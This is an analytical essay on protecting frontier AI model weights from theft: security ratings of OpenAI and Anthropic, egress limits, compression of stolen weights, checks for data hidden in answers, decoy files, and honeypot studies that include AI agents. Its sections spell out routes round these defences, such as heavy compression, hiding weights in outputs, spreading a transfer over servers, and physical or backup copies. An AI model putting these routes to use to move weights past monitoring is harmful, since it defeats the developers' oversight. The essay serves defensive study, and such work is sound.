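On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below RAND's Security Level 3 (SL3) (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former US National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Reuters could not independently verify the report.

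Other outlets reported the rating slightly differently. The Israeli news site ynet, in *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), puts the companies at SL3 or slightly below it, while Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, puts both below it. The difference matters because SL3 is the level at which a company should usually stop criminal syndicates and insiders.

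Most of the coverage was about China. Anthropic and its critics hardly disagree about state attackers, because the company had already put targeted attacks by states out of scope. It wrote in its August report that no leading developer, itself included, could yet hold off such attackers. The remaining dispute is whether Anthropic is as well protected against criminals as its own standard requires. A rating just under SL3 doesn't settle this, because a company could fully meet Anthropic's ASL-3 standard and still fall short of RAND's SL3. RAND's level includes insiders, while Anthropic's standard excludes those with the most access.

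Anthropic objected to how the newspaper had characterised the assessments and said that RAND had made them without access to the company's internal systems. This is a fair objection to treating the rating as a measurement. An outside assessor compares what is known about a company with a list of protections and judges which class of attacker the company could resist, but doesn't try to break in, as a tester would. Without access to the systems, the assessor has to rely on published statements, interviews and whatever else people who know the company will share.

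The assessor may mark a company down for lacking a control that it has but keeps secret, or credit it with a control that exists on paper but fails in practice. In the example of the engineer's credentials, the storage was closed to ordinary staff, which would have looked good in an assessment. Only an attack revealed that the job scheduler ran under an account with too many permissions.

A rating can still cover things that a red team can't, such as bribery or a year of preparation by a foreign intelligence service. An assessor can ask how many employees can read the weights and how many copies exist, then reason about what such an attacker would do. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an online essay, gives a similar estimate of roughly SL3 for leading AI companies in general. The agreement is only weak evidence for the figure, because the two outside estimates may rest on the same public information.

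RAND's suggestions for SL3 include a well-funded outside red team with access to designs and code. An assessor without inside access would have to rely mainly on Anthropic's own brief mentions of red-teamers and penetration testers to decide whether the company meets that suggestion.

### Copies in other companies' data centres

Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Claude in their own data centres, so they hold machines with Anthropic's weights on them. In an online dispute in late 2025, a critic argued that this put Anthropic in breach of its own policy, which promised that it would be highly protected against corporate espionage teams. The critic said Anthropic couldn't keep that promise, because if a senior executive at one of the cloud companies approved a theft, that company's team could get almost unlimited physical access to the machines, alter access records and extract the weights from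 a running server. The critic thought a theft was unlikely, and estimated a chance of about 6 percent that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year.

Anthropic's deputy head of security replied that the company extends ASL-3 protections to every environment where its models run, including clouds, and had made no exceptions, but gave no details because Anthropic could not discuss particular partnerships. Another employee first argued that the May 2025 change on sophisticated insiders put the scenario out of scope. When pressed on the definition, this employee said they had taken "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with authorised access to the weights, and didn't know why the policy was worded more broadly. Under that reading, cloud staff who could reach a machine but had no authorised access to the weights would be in scope. The employee didn't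 know all the details but had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against such staff.

On the technical question, another participant pointed to Amazon's Nitro System, hardware designed so that no Amazon employee can read a customer's data, whatever their privileges. The security firm NCC Group had reviewed the system and found no gaps that would undermine that claim. The critic answered that people with unlimited physical access to computers have a long record of defeating their protections. The critic added that Anthropic had itself published a paper on what data centres would need to resist such attacks, much of which was not yet standard practice.

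The critic was persuasive about the wording, and an Anthropic employee conceded part of that point. Both sides have much less evidence about the machines. NCC Group's review is a reason to doubt that a lone technician at Amazon could simply read the weights, but it doesn't cover the other two companies, and it was a review of the design rather than an attack by people with tools and time. The critic had no demonstration that anyone could extract Claude from one of these servers.

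If a red team confined to Anthropic's own network failed to capture a flag in Anthropic's storage, the result would apply only to that storage and the routes into it, not to the copies of the weights at Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent controls, including penetration testing, but has not disclosed who does this testing or whether it ever includes someone with physical access to a server. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company expects its weights to become harder to protect, partly because it keeps adding computing power from providers whose security is uneven.

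## How hard is it to move terabytes of weights out unnoticed?

Anthropic has not disclosed how low its egress limits are, so outsiders can't tell how long the limits would delay a thief. For any given limit, the delay is easy to calculate from the size of the model, how far the thief can compress it, and how fast data can leave before somebody stops the transfer.

### The arithmetic of a transfer

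The formula is:

transfer time = size in bits ÷ (compression factor × usable rate)

The size is the number of parameters (individual weights) multiplied by the number of bits that store each one. The compression factor is 1 if the thief sends the files unchanged, and 16 if the thief first shrinks them to a sixteenth of their size. The usable rate is how fast the thief can send data without hitting a cap or setting off an alarm, which may be a small fraction of what the connection can carry.

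A model with 2 trillion parameters of 8 bits each takes up 16 trillion bits, or 2 terabytes. Transferring it would take about 4.4 hours at one gigabit (a billion bits) per second, 18.5 days at 10 megabits per second, and 185 days at 1 megabit per second. A four-kilobyte flag has only 32,000 bits, which would take about a thirtieth of a second even at the slowest of these speeds.

| What leaves | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second | At 1 megabit per second |
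|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 4 kilobytes | 0.00003 seconds | 0.003 seconds | 0.03 seconds |
| Small decoy | 2 gigabytes | 16 seconds | 27 minutes | 4.4 hours |
| Whole model | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 18.5 days | 185 days |

The alarm in the earlier example was set at 50 gigabytes a day, or about 4.6 megabits per second, so the testers had to spread the transfer over forty days to stay under it. Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, considers a much lower rate of 1 gigabyte a day, at which 2 terabytes would take 2,000 days.

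A long transfer helps defenders only if they have some chance of noticing it. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) models this as a fixed chance of detection each day, p, so a theft lasting T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T. Brown and colleagues assume that p is 0.1 percent, which means a thief would complete the 185-day transfer 83 percent of the time. If p were 1 percent, the thief would succeed only 16 percent of the time. They acknowledge that the true value depends heavily on the situation, so a slow transfer gives little protection to a developer with poor monitoring.

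Developers of leading models mostly keep their sizes secret and are rarely more specific than Anthropic's phrase "multi-terabyte". A commenter on Rinberg's *text compression can help secure model weights* (2026) cites Elon Musk, the head of xAI, as claiming that Grok-3 and Grok-4 have 3 trillion parameters and that Grok-5 would have 6 trillion. Three trillion parameters would fill 1.5 terabytes at 4 bits each, or 3 terabytes at 8 bits. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that anyone may download, is much smaller, with about 120 billion parameters. At 8 bits each, they would fill 120 gigabytes and take 11 days to send at 1 megabit per second. The 2-terabyte example is therefore plausible for a leading model, but a real one could be several times larger or smaller, and the transfer time would change in proportion.

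### How an egress limit works

To set up an egress limit, a developer draws a boundary around the machines that hold the weights and sends all data leaving it through a few guarded connections. A meter counts this data, and once the hourly or daily total reaches the limit, the connections slow down or stop. Incoming data, such as customers' questions, doesn't count.

Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), an early detailed case for such limits, proposes an inner data centre that holds the weights and generates the answers, and an outer one that deals with customers and holds no weights. Little besides the answers has to leave the inner centre, so its upload limit can be low.

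The limit has to cover the combined traffic of all the machines inside the boundary. If each of 10,000 servers had its own limit of 1 megabit per second, a thief who controlled them all could take the whole 2-terabyte model in 27 minutes, because each server would have to send only 200 megabytes. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives a theft spread over 10,000 servers as an example of a leak that would be over before anyone could intervene.

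The developer can't set the limit below what customers need. Rinberg estimates that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day and that a leading model is about the same size. If so, a limit just high enough for ordinary traffic would let the whole model out in about a day. The commenter who cited the Grok figures thought that the daily output and the model size were both between 1 and 10 terabytes for a single data centre, which gives a similar answer.

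Another commenter objected that a thief who used the whole allowance would leave none for customers, and somebody would surely notice if every request failed for 24 hours. Rinberg agreed. A thief who wants to stay hidden can use only the spare capacity the developer keeps for busy periods, or must hide the weights inside genuine answers. Rinberg's one-day figure is the least time defenders would have against a thief who didn't care about being noticed. A day is still valuable, because without the limit the theft might take minutes.

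Redwood Research was more hopeful that a developer could make the allowance smaller than the model. For example, a model's unused drafts and intermediate reasoning can stay inside the boundary, and researchers who need large amounts of its output can work there too. The post gives the example of a hypothetical future GPT-6 of 100 terabytes that writes a short book for every person on Earth. If each token (a word or word fragment) took up 0.1 bits after compression, all 8 billion books would fill about 10 terabytes, a tenth of the model's size.

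That result depends on compressing the text to 0.1 bits per token. In a small experiment by Redwood Research, compression got below 1 bit per token, but 0.1 looked unlikely without further measures. At 1 bit per token, the books would take up as much space as the model. The post estimates about a 25 percent chance that the proposal would cheaply force thieves to get past a data centre's physical security, and about a 60 percent chance that it would be a useful extra defence.

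### Why hardware makes a difference

If a program enforces the limit, an intruder with enough control of the network may be able to change it. A hardware limit is harder to remove. The developer can install a cable or device that physically can't carry more than a certain number of bits per second, so even an intruder who controls every computer inside the boundary can't send data faster. The device doesn't have to distinguish stolen weights from legitimate answers, and it works even if nobody has noticed the intruder. Redwood Research suggests adding several independent meters to the same cable, some built from unusual hardware, in case the standard equipment has a hidden back door.

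Anthropic's controls, as described, seem to depend more on detection. In its May 2025 report, it called the egress limits more experimental than its other main measures, most of which follow established practice. Its security systems can block traffic when an unusual amount of outgoing data suggests theft. In February 2026, Anthropic mentioned employees who watch for jobs using unusual amounts of outgoing bandwidth.

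This arrangement can catch a careless thief quickly, but a patient one might stay below the level that attracts attention. Anthropic plans to lower the limits, which would make that harder. Setting them has also been useful because the company first had to find out how data was leaving its systems. It wrote that it may eventually have to keep weights on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside.

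*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from March 2026, describes how a developer might resist attacks by the most capable states, which is the fifth and highest of RAND's security levels. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants developers to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, though they don't necessarily endorse all of it.

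In the draft, the developer keeps its most sensitive models in "weight enclaves", small isolated networks inside a larger air-gapped one. Each enclave occupies a single building, and hardware limits how fast data can leave it. Staff have to carry larger transfers on encrypted physical media. To save bandwidth, the developer can move systems that use a lot of data into the enclave, or remove a model's reasoning from its answers before they leave.

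Thiergart and colleagues say their main assumption is that the weights are much larger than the output that has to leave. If they aren't, the developer needs other controls. Rinberg estimates that a model serving the public would fail this condition within days. The draft, however, is mainly for a company whose most valuable model does AI research internally. Such a model might produce just as much text, but most of it could stay inside, and only the conclusions would have to leave.

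The draft gives no figure for the cap because the right one depends on the model's size and how long the developer wants a theft to take. Stealing the 2 terabytes in the example would take a year under a cap of about 5.5 gigabytes a day. The draft also builds on a NIST control that calls for regular exfiltration tests, but the guidance that Thiergart and colleagues add to it doesn't specify what the testers should try to take.

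### How far a thief can compress the weights

A cap of 5.5 gigabytes a day would be much too high if the thief could first make the model smaller. Companies already compress models to run them more cheaply, usually by storing each weight in fewer bits, but they can't compress them very far because the result has to run quickly and well. Brown and colleagues point out that a thief doesn't have this constraint. The thief can accept damage to the model during the transfer and repair much of it later with extra training, which costs far less than training a model from scratch.

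Brown and colleagues divide the weights into small groups and replace each group with a reference to the most similar entry in a shared list of patterns. They then compress the remaining difference the same way, up to four times. After rebuilding an approximate model from the list, they train it further on ordinary text and instructions.

They report that thieves could compress models by 16 to 100 times, cutting a transfer from months to days. Brown and Mazeika's earlier version of the work, *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, reported compression of up to 16 times. In the worked example, a factor of 16 would cut the transfer at 1 megabit per second from 185 days to about 12.

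That calculation makes the theft look slightly easier than it would be, because Brown and colleagues measure compression from 16-bit weights and the example starts from 8-bit weights. Going from 16 bits to 8 already halves the file size, so the number of bits left per parameter is a better guide. The table shows what Brown and colleagues measured on two small open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and how long the 2-trillion-parameter example would take to move out at the same number of bits per parameter. The scores come from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, on which guessing earns about 25 percent.

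| Model tested | Bits per parameter | MMLU score before | MMLU score after | Time for the 2-trillion-parameter example at 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 56.5 | 55.5 | 47 days |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 56.5 | 54.9 | 27 days |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 56.5 | 48.4 | 13 days |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 70.5 | 65.5 | 70 days |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 70.5 | 61.2 | 52 days |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.5 | 70.5 | 48.5 | 35 days |

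The figure of 16 times comes from the second row, where the smaller model lost only 1.6 points. The exact ratio is just under 14, which gives a transfer of 27 days. A 12-day transfer would take 0.5 bits per parameter, but the smaller model had already lost 8 points at 0.58. Even so, cutting the transfer from 185 days to 27 would raise the thief's chance of success from 16 percent to 76 percent, assuming a 1 percent chance of detection each day.

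The larger model did worse, losing 5 points at about 3 bits per parameter and 22 points at 1.5. Brown and colleagues gave it much less repair training, 50 million tokens instead of a billion, which may explain the difference. When compressed with a standard method designed for running models, it scored about the same at 3 bits and much worse at 1.5.

The evidence for compressing weights 100 times is thinner. Brown and colleagues compressed Meta's Llama-3-70B to 0.1 bits per parameter, a factor of 160, and found that the rebuilt weights were still numerically close to the originals. They took this to suggest that larger models are easier to compress. But they didn't test what the rebuilt model could do, and small numerical errors can add up across many layers. The largest model whose abilities they tested had 7 billion parameters, nearly 300 times fewer than the model in the worked example.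 It is unknown whether a leading model would keep its most valuable skills after this much compression, and a multiple-choice exam would be a poor test of those skills.

Brown and colleagues also modelled the theft of a GPT-4-sized model, which they assumed had 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each. The thief hides weight data in the model's answers to accounts the thief controls. With their highest estimates of the number of accounts and of how much data each answer could hide, the formula gives about 6,000 days if the model produces only text, or about 188 days if the weights are first compressed 32-fold. If each user also receives one image a day, the theft takes 118 days without compression and less than 4 days with it. If each user also receives half an hour of audio and half an hour of video a day, the thief could extract even the uncompressed model in under four hours.

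The type of output can therefore matter more than compression. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model's servers separate from those that produce images, sound and video, so that the connection to the servers holding its weights needs to carry only text. Their estimates leave out two things that would help defenders. A thief who sends more data may be easier to catch, and compressing the weights uses computing power on the developer's own machines, which somebody might notice.

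### Three ways of changing the weights

Brown and colleagues tried three defences that change the weights. In the first, they further trained a small model on 100 million tokens to make its weights less similar to one another and so harder to compress. This made compression only 3 to 10 percent harder. If the compressed files grew by the same percentage, a 27-day theft would take at most about three days longer.

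In the second defence, the developer keeps rearranging the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen on different days should no longer fit together. Brown and colleagues found that an attacker could undo much of this rearranging. They recovered a useful version of a single layer with little computation, but recovering a whole model this way was much harder. The defence might slow a thief down, but the experiments do not show by how much.

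The third, a forensic watermark, gave the best results. It is a hidden 128-bit mark in the weights that records when and where a particular copy was in use. Adding it to one layer took a tenth of a second, and Brown and colleagues could still read it without error after training the model on another 1.2 million tokens. They did not test it against someone trying to remove it. Heavy compression changes nearly all of the weights, so it might damage the mark.

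A watermark doesn't slow the transfer. It can help a developer prove that a model is stolen and find the machine it came from, if the developer can examine the stolen weights. A government that runs the model in secret probably wouldn't allow that.

### Checking the model's answers for hidden data

If a thief has to hide the weights in ordinary answers, the developer can try to reduce how much data each answer can hide. Karvonen proposed using a second language model to flag text that looks improbable, which would catch an answer full of meaningless numbers. Rinberg and colleagues note in their 2025 study of a stricter check that such a filter is less useful against data hidden in fluent prose.

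The check relies on how software turns a model's probabilities into text. The software picks each token using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Anyone who has the same model, question and seed can repeat the process and should get almost exactly the same answer. If an intruder changes words to encode stolen data, those words will differ from the ones in the repeated answer.

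The developer records every question, answer and seed. A separate, well-protected server then checks a random sample of the answers to see whether the model would have chosen each token. This takes less computing time than generating the answers again, because the server can check all the tokens of a finished answer at once.

Honest answers don't always match perfectly, because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the order of their calculations. For about 2 percent of tokens in the study, the choice was close enough for rounding to change it. An intruder can hide data in these tokens without being caught, so Rinberg and colleagues calculated an upper limit on how much information could get past the checker.

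The researchers tested four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 questions from real conversations. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the limit was below 0.5 percent of the information that the answers could otherwise carry. Theft would take more than 200 times as long, so a 1-terabyte model that could have been stolen in a day would take more than 200 days. If a 1-megabit connection carried only text answers and the same percentage applied, the 27-day theft in the worked example would take over 14 years.

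The false-alarm rate is less clear, because the study gives it as 1 percent in one place and 0.01 percent in another. For a million honest tokens, those rates would mean 10,000 false alarms or 100. A security team could probably combine many small signals before investigating anyone, but Rinberg and colleagues leave open how best to do that.

The 200-fold figure also comes from measurements of honest traffic, not from tests against a skilled attacker. An attacker might find questions that produce more close calls than usual, which Rinberg and colleagues describe as an open problem. They assume that the checking server and the records are secure, that the intruder can't predict which answers the server will check, and that no data leaves through side channels such as the timing of messages. A thief who sent the weights out by a route other than the recorded answers would not face the 200-fold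 delay.

Delaying a theft is more useful for some models than for others. Rinberg and colleagues argue that a theft lasting years may be pointless because the model will be obsolete by the end. That is reasonable if the thief is a commercial rival, but less reassuring if the model could help someone build a weapon, since, as Nevo pointed out, a newer model doesn't make the old one any less dangerous.

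### Compressing the answers to lower the limit

The developer can also slow a theft by shrinking the legitimate traffic, which allows a lower cap without cutting customers off. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of doing this. All three use a smaller, less sensitive model outside the boundary to help rebuild the answers.

The simplest method compresses text without losing any of it. The smaller model predicts the next token, and the protected side sends only enough information to correct the prediction, so common phrases take almost no data to send. With an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model, this method shrank real chatbot conversations to 18 percent of their original size. Rinberg and colleagues reduced that to 9 percent by training small add-ons for particular subjects, such as programming or creative writing. The figure was 10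 percent when software had to choose the add-on from the customer's question alone.

In the second method, the large model rewrites its answer as briefly as possible before sending it to the customer. On competition mathematics problems, the compressed answers took up 3 to 4 percent of the original size. The researchers checked that choosing the most compressible version didn't make answers less accurate, but they didn't measure whether the explanations were as clear.

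The third method resembles the game of twenty questions. Claude Haiku, Anthropic's small model, tries a problem and asks Claude Opus, the large one, ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt. Only the ten answers, one bit each, have to leave the protected side. On the easier sets of tests, Haiku then solved 23 to 72 percent of the problems that it had failed before and Opus could solve. On the harder sets, it solved 7 to 38 percent of such problems.

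Much of that improvement would have happened without Opus. When Haiku answered its own questions, it did about as well on many of the easier tests, and better on one hard mathematics test. Opus also had access to the correct solution while answering. Rinberg acknowledges that the method is far from ready to serve customers. It seems least suited to open-ended requests for advice or fiction, which the study didn't test.

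Lossless compression is therefore the best basis for an estimate. If a developer sends out a terabyte of text a day and can compress it to 9 percent of its size, it can lower the daily cap from that much to about 90 gigabytes. Moving the 2-terabyte model out would then take 22 days instead of two.

But the thief can compress too. At 1.15 bits per parameter, the same model fills only 288 gigabytes and would take just over three days to move out, which erases most of the developer's gain. This is close to the worst case for the developer, because it assumes that the thief uses the whole allowance and ignores the loss of quality. Still, it shows why a cap based on the size of the stored files could be more than ten times too high for models stored at 16 bits per parameter.

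The savings from compressing answers and from checking them probably don't multiply either. Compression removes the predictable part of an answer, but a thief hides data in the unpredictable part, which still has to cross the boundary. Compression also requires both sides to run the smaller model and get identical results, and the same rounding differences that complicate checking answers could make a compressed answer unreadable.

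### Routes that escape the formula

The formula applies to weights that leave through a metered connection, not to weights carried out on a storage drive. If someone carries a 2-terabyte drive out of a building and reaches another computer an hour later, the average speed is about 4.4 gigabits per second, thousands of times faster than the 1-megabit connection. Redwood Research therefore combines its upload limit with a single entrance, searches of everyone who leaves and staff who work in groups. It considers it a considerable success to force attackers to attempt physical theft, because far fewer of them can do that than can break in over the internet.

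Strict limits on network transfers can create a physical route for theft. Under Thiergart and colleagues' draft, staff would have to carry data on encrypted drives whenever a transfer was too large for the network cap. A thief would need the key as well as the drive. But the company would have to protect the drives, the keys and the people who handle them, and a test of the network cap would not cover any of these.

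Backups are another gap, because a limit on one group of machines doesn't slow the theft of a copy kept elsewhere. Anthropic has technical controls that stop anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside its security perimeter. These should prevent many accidental copies, but they can't protect a copy that is already outside. A developer would overestimate its security if it measured how long theft would take through its best-protected connection while an old backup could be copied through a faster one.

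Some secrets are too small for a cap on outgoing data to protect. Companies often adapt a model with an add-on of 10 to 200 megabytes, like those that Rinberg and colleagues trained for different subjects. Rinberg estimates that a team using a model on its own premises might send out 0.7 gigabytes a day. At that rate, sending out an add-on could take between 20 minutes and 7 hours. Much of the source code and research that would help a rival build a similar model is also small.

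An intruder who controls the servers may also leave the weights in place, query the model there without the usual monitoring, and take only the answers. Redwood Research considers this less harmful than a full theft, since the developer can end it by regaining control of the machines. A low egress limit would restrict the number of answers but would hardly hinder someone who wanted a few pages of dangerous instructions.

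Copies of the weights at other companies may be the largest gap. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, part of the dispute over Anthropic's cloud partners, makes the general point that a developer's weights can be no safer than the companies that host them. If the developer allows only a megabit per second of outbound traffic but one host allows a gigabit, a thief with access to both would use the host, and the theft would take hours instead of months. The controls Anthropic listed for its partners in May 2025 include audit logs and protection against insiders, but not egress limits, though its partners may well have such limits anyway.

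## Can a decoy file pass for real weights?

A two-terabyte decoy takes as long to copy out of a network as a two-terabyte model if the testers send both files unchanged over the same connection. But real weights also have a format, a set of permissions, and machines that read them every day. A decoy may lack any of these, and each difference can make it easier or harder to take than the model.

### What a decoy has to match

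| Property | Mismatch that makes the decoy easier to take | Mismatch that makes it harder to take |
|---|---|---|
| Size | It is smaller, so it leaves sooner and may stay below an alarm's threshold | It is larger than the model |
| File format | Monitoring software doesn't recognise the format as a model | The format is unusual enough to attract attention |
| Pattern of the numbers | Zeros or repeated values shrink to almost nothing | Random numbers hardly shrink at all without loss |
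| Name and location | An obvious name saves the search, or the folder is outside the guarded storage | It is in a place where no thief would look |
| Permissions | More people and programs can read it than can read the weights | No running program can read it, so there is no account to take over |
| Encryption | It is in plain form | No server ever loads the key, so testers can't take the key from one |
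| Regular traffic | Defenders pay little attention to a file that no service needs | There are no legitimate reads for the testers to hide among |

A decoy file's contents are easy to get wrong. Any common compression program would shrink two terabytes of zeros to a few gigabytes at most. Random numbers have the opposite problem, because testers can't compress them heavily and then repair them, as a thief can with real weights. Brown and colleagues gave random weights the same repair training as their compressed models, and the result did no better than guessing. So testers who compress a random decoy to a fourteenth of its size can't show that they have kept anything of value.

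A working model whose loss would do the developer little harm would be better. It could be an open-weight model with some extra training, so that an intruder can't match it to the published copy. The testers could then rebuild it outside and show that it still answers questions. It would also pass for real weights if an intruder read a few megabytes to check whether the numbers look trained, or ran the model. Running it, though, takes many chips and a job on the cluster that somebody might notice.

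The permissions on real weights are harder to copy. Anthropic said in May 2025 that an employee who needs access to weights has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and that the permission then expires automatically. If the decoy is outside this system, testers avoid one of the main obstacles to a theft. If it is inside, the approver sees a request for a model nobody works on, which is more suspicious than a request for the real one.

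Regular traffic may be the hardest property to imitate. Servers load a model in use whenever they start up, so a thief's read of the file may be one among many. A thief can also copy the weights from the memory of a server that is already running them. If no machine loads the decoy, a thief can't hide among other reads or copy it from memory. The developer could have some servers load the decoy on a schedule, but this would take up expensive hardware, and an intruder might still notice that the decoy gets no questions from customers.

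The decoy's name also has to suit the company. *PHANTOM* (2026), a study of fake credentials, criticises existing decoys for being generic and builds details of the organisation into its own. For weights, this means using a name that appears in job settings, documents and colleagues' messages. An outsider might accept a plausible invented name, but an employee who knows which models the company has trained probably wouldn't.

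### Decoys as alarms

Security teams also plant decoys to catch real intruders, which is how Anthropic uses its honeypots. A honeypot can be a whole fake system, while a canary token is a single planted item that raises an alarm when someone uses it. Both rely on legitimate users having no reason to touch them. *Incorporating Deception into CyberBattleSim* (2021) explains that attackers touch decoys because most things on a network are real, so they tend to assume that decoys are too, even when there is evidence against it.

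NVIDIA's *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries* describes an alarm inside a model file. The alarm relies on pickle, a file format that can contain commands that run when someone loads the file. An engineer gets a unique domain name from Thinkst, a company that sells canary tokens, and adds a few lines of code to the file to look up that name. The engineer puts the file where authorised users are unlikely to go. If an intruder copies the file and loads it, the model works normally, but the lookup alerts the security team. Because each name is unique, the team also knows which copy the intruder took.

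The alarm goes off when someone loads the file, which may be after the whole file has left the network. In that case, it can reveal a weakness in the defences but can't stop the transfer. It wouldn't go off if a thief loaded the file on a machine with no internet connection, or if testers copied the file and never opened it. NVIDIA itself prefers safetensors, a safer format that stores the numbers without commands. At a company that keeps its real models in safetensors, a lone pickle file would look out of place. An alarm in the storage system that goes off when anyone reads the decoy would avoid these problems.

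### One file with two jobs

A decoy file used as an alarm should alert the developer as soon as anyone touches it. A test target should set off only the alarms that the real weights would, so a developer that uses the same decoy as a test target will overestimate its chance of detecting a theft.

If the 27-day transfer of a compressed model carries a 1 percent chance of detection each day, ordinary monitoring would catch the thief about 24 percent of the time. If the testers' decoy also contains an alarm that goes off 90 percent of the time when someone reads the file, and the two chances are independent, the defenders would catch the testers about 92 percent of the time. The developer might report that figure, although a thief who took the real file would still escape about three times in four.

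The developer may also wrongly record a failed capture when the testers suspected an alarm and chose to leave the file alone. To avoid both errors, the control team could switch off the decoy's own alarm for the test or have it alert only them. Counting only the other alarms afterwards isn't enough, because the decoy's alert would already have made the defenders more watchful.

### The Tularosa experiment

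The best evidence on whether skilled people recognise decoys comes from *The Tularosa Study*, by Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, in which more than 130 professional red-teamers each attacked a simulated company network. Each network had 50 real machines, 130 user accounts, and files and logs that staff had created to make it look in use. Some networks also had 50 decoy machines, which answered scans almost exactly as real machines would, but every attempt to break into one failed.

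*Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analyses the first day's results for 123 participants in four groups. The researchers warned two of the groups that there might be deception on the network. EternalBlue, in the last column, is a well-known Windows attack that worked on several of the real machines.

| Group | Participants | Successful attacks reported, average | Alerts for EternalBlue attacks on real machines, average |
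|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 8.4 | 3.87 |
| No decoys, warning | 28 | 4.8 | 3.82 |
| Decoys, no warning | 30 | 2.3 | 2.90 |
| Decoys and warning | 30 | 1.9 | 0.87 |

Only one participant correctly identified any decoys. This person had received the warning and also mistook several real machines for fakes, writing that "every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot". Everyone who faced decoys set off a decoy alarm before reporting a successful attack on a real machine. Six people in the decoy groups copied out valuable files, compared with 13 in the other groups, a difference just short of statistical significance.

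Participants who faced decoys without a warning often blamed themselves or their tools and tried again. Their screens showed nearly three times as many failed EternalBlue attempts as any other group's. A warning without decoys had no statistically significant effect, though one person in that group complained that the network "was filled with deception".

The warning didn't help people avoid decoys. Warned participants touched their first decoy after about 12 minutes on average, compared with 21 minutes for unwarned participants, perhaps because they went looking for the deception. But only 11 of them tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 in the unwarned group. Accounts differ on how much warned participants touched decoys overall. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues counted more scans of decoys among warned participants, while a passage from Ferguson-Walter's thesis, quoted in *A Descriptive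 Model for Modelling Attacker Decision-Making in Cyber-Deception* (2025), puts scans, probes and touches all higher among the unwarned.

Later analyses mostly support the main result. *Exploratory Data Analysis of Defensive Cyber Deception Experimentation* draws on more than 200 gigabytes of the study's network traffic. It also found decoys more effective when attackers knew deception was present, and suggests the effect lasts. According to *Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* (2021), participants who believed in the deception were more likely to report confusion and self-doubt.

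The experiment was only partly realistic. Participants had one day for the task, while more than half said their usual jobs last a week or longer, and they faced no consequences if detected. The alarms show what defenders could have seen, but nobody was defending the network, so the experiment did not test how defenders would have responded.

The researchers deliberately set no flags, because a fixed target would have changed how participants behaved. Tests of weight security usually give the red team a fixed target. Such a test can show whether the team could reach the target, but for the same reason it is weaker evidence of how a thief would choose what to take.

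A newer project, GAMBiT, tested whether network features can exploit attackers' biases, such as loss aversion. *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics* (2025) describes skilled attackers working for two eight-hour days on a simulated company network. One of the project's three experiments left these features out as a control, according to *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (2025). Some features drew attackers towards fast but risky options, and *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (2025) reports more security alerts on the networks that had them. A tempting decoy could therefore lead a red team to set off more alerts than a thief would when quietly copying the real file.

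### AI agents and decoys

AI agents can be much better at recognising decoys when they know what to look for. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) tested agents built on three models of about 30 billion parameters. Agents with no special instructions correctly identified 19 percent of honeypots, while those with a guide to the known signs identified 97 percent. Both groups saw nearly the same evidence, so the difference came from how they interpreted it. However, the honeypots were well-known open-source programs, and no such guide exists for a decoy that a developer makes itself.

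Detection also varies with the agent and the honeypot. *Honeyval* (2026) tested agents such as Claude Code and Gemini CLI against honeypots that were fake web servers run by language models, and detection rates ranged from 4 to 85 percent.

A decoy's placement may matter more than its appearance. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) describes two sessions in which an agent ignored decoys beside a real weakness, found a leaked key and exported the protected records in six requests. When Ghifiardi replaced the leaked key with a fake one, an agent used the fake in 19 of 20 sessions. The fake key helped identify the attacker but prevented no additional thefts, because removing the real key had already stopped them all.

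These were small models in a simple laboratory system, but the same reasoning applies to weights. A thief who has already found the real model doesn't need to open the decoy next to it. One of Ghifiardi's legitimate agents also took the decoy, although it already had the correct key. If a developer's own AI agents search its storage, they might set off alarms that human staff would not.

An agent can also be wrong about what it has captured. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) planted fake secrets in web applications and diverted any attacker that touched one to a separate copy of the application. Claude Opus 4.8 broke into 26 of 40 real applications without this defence and 5 with it. ARTEX, an attack program that criminals and spies have used, broke into 20 of the 40 without the defence and none with it, though only 31 of the defended runs were valid.

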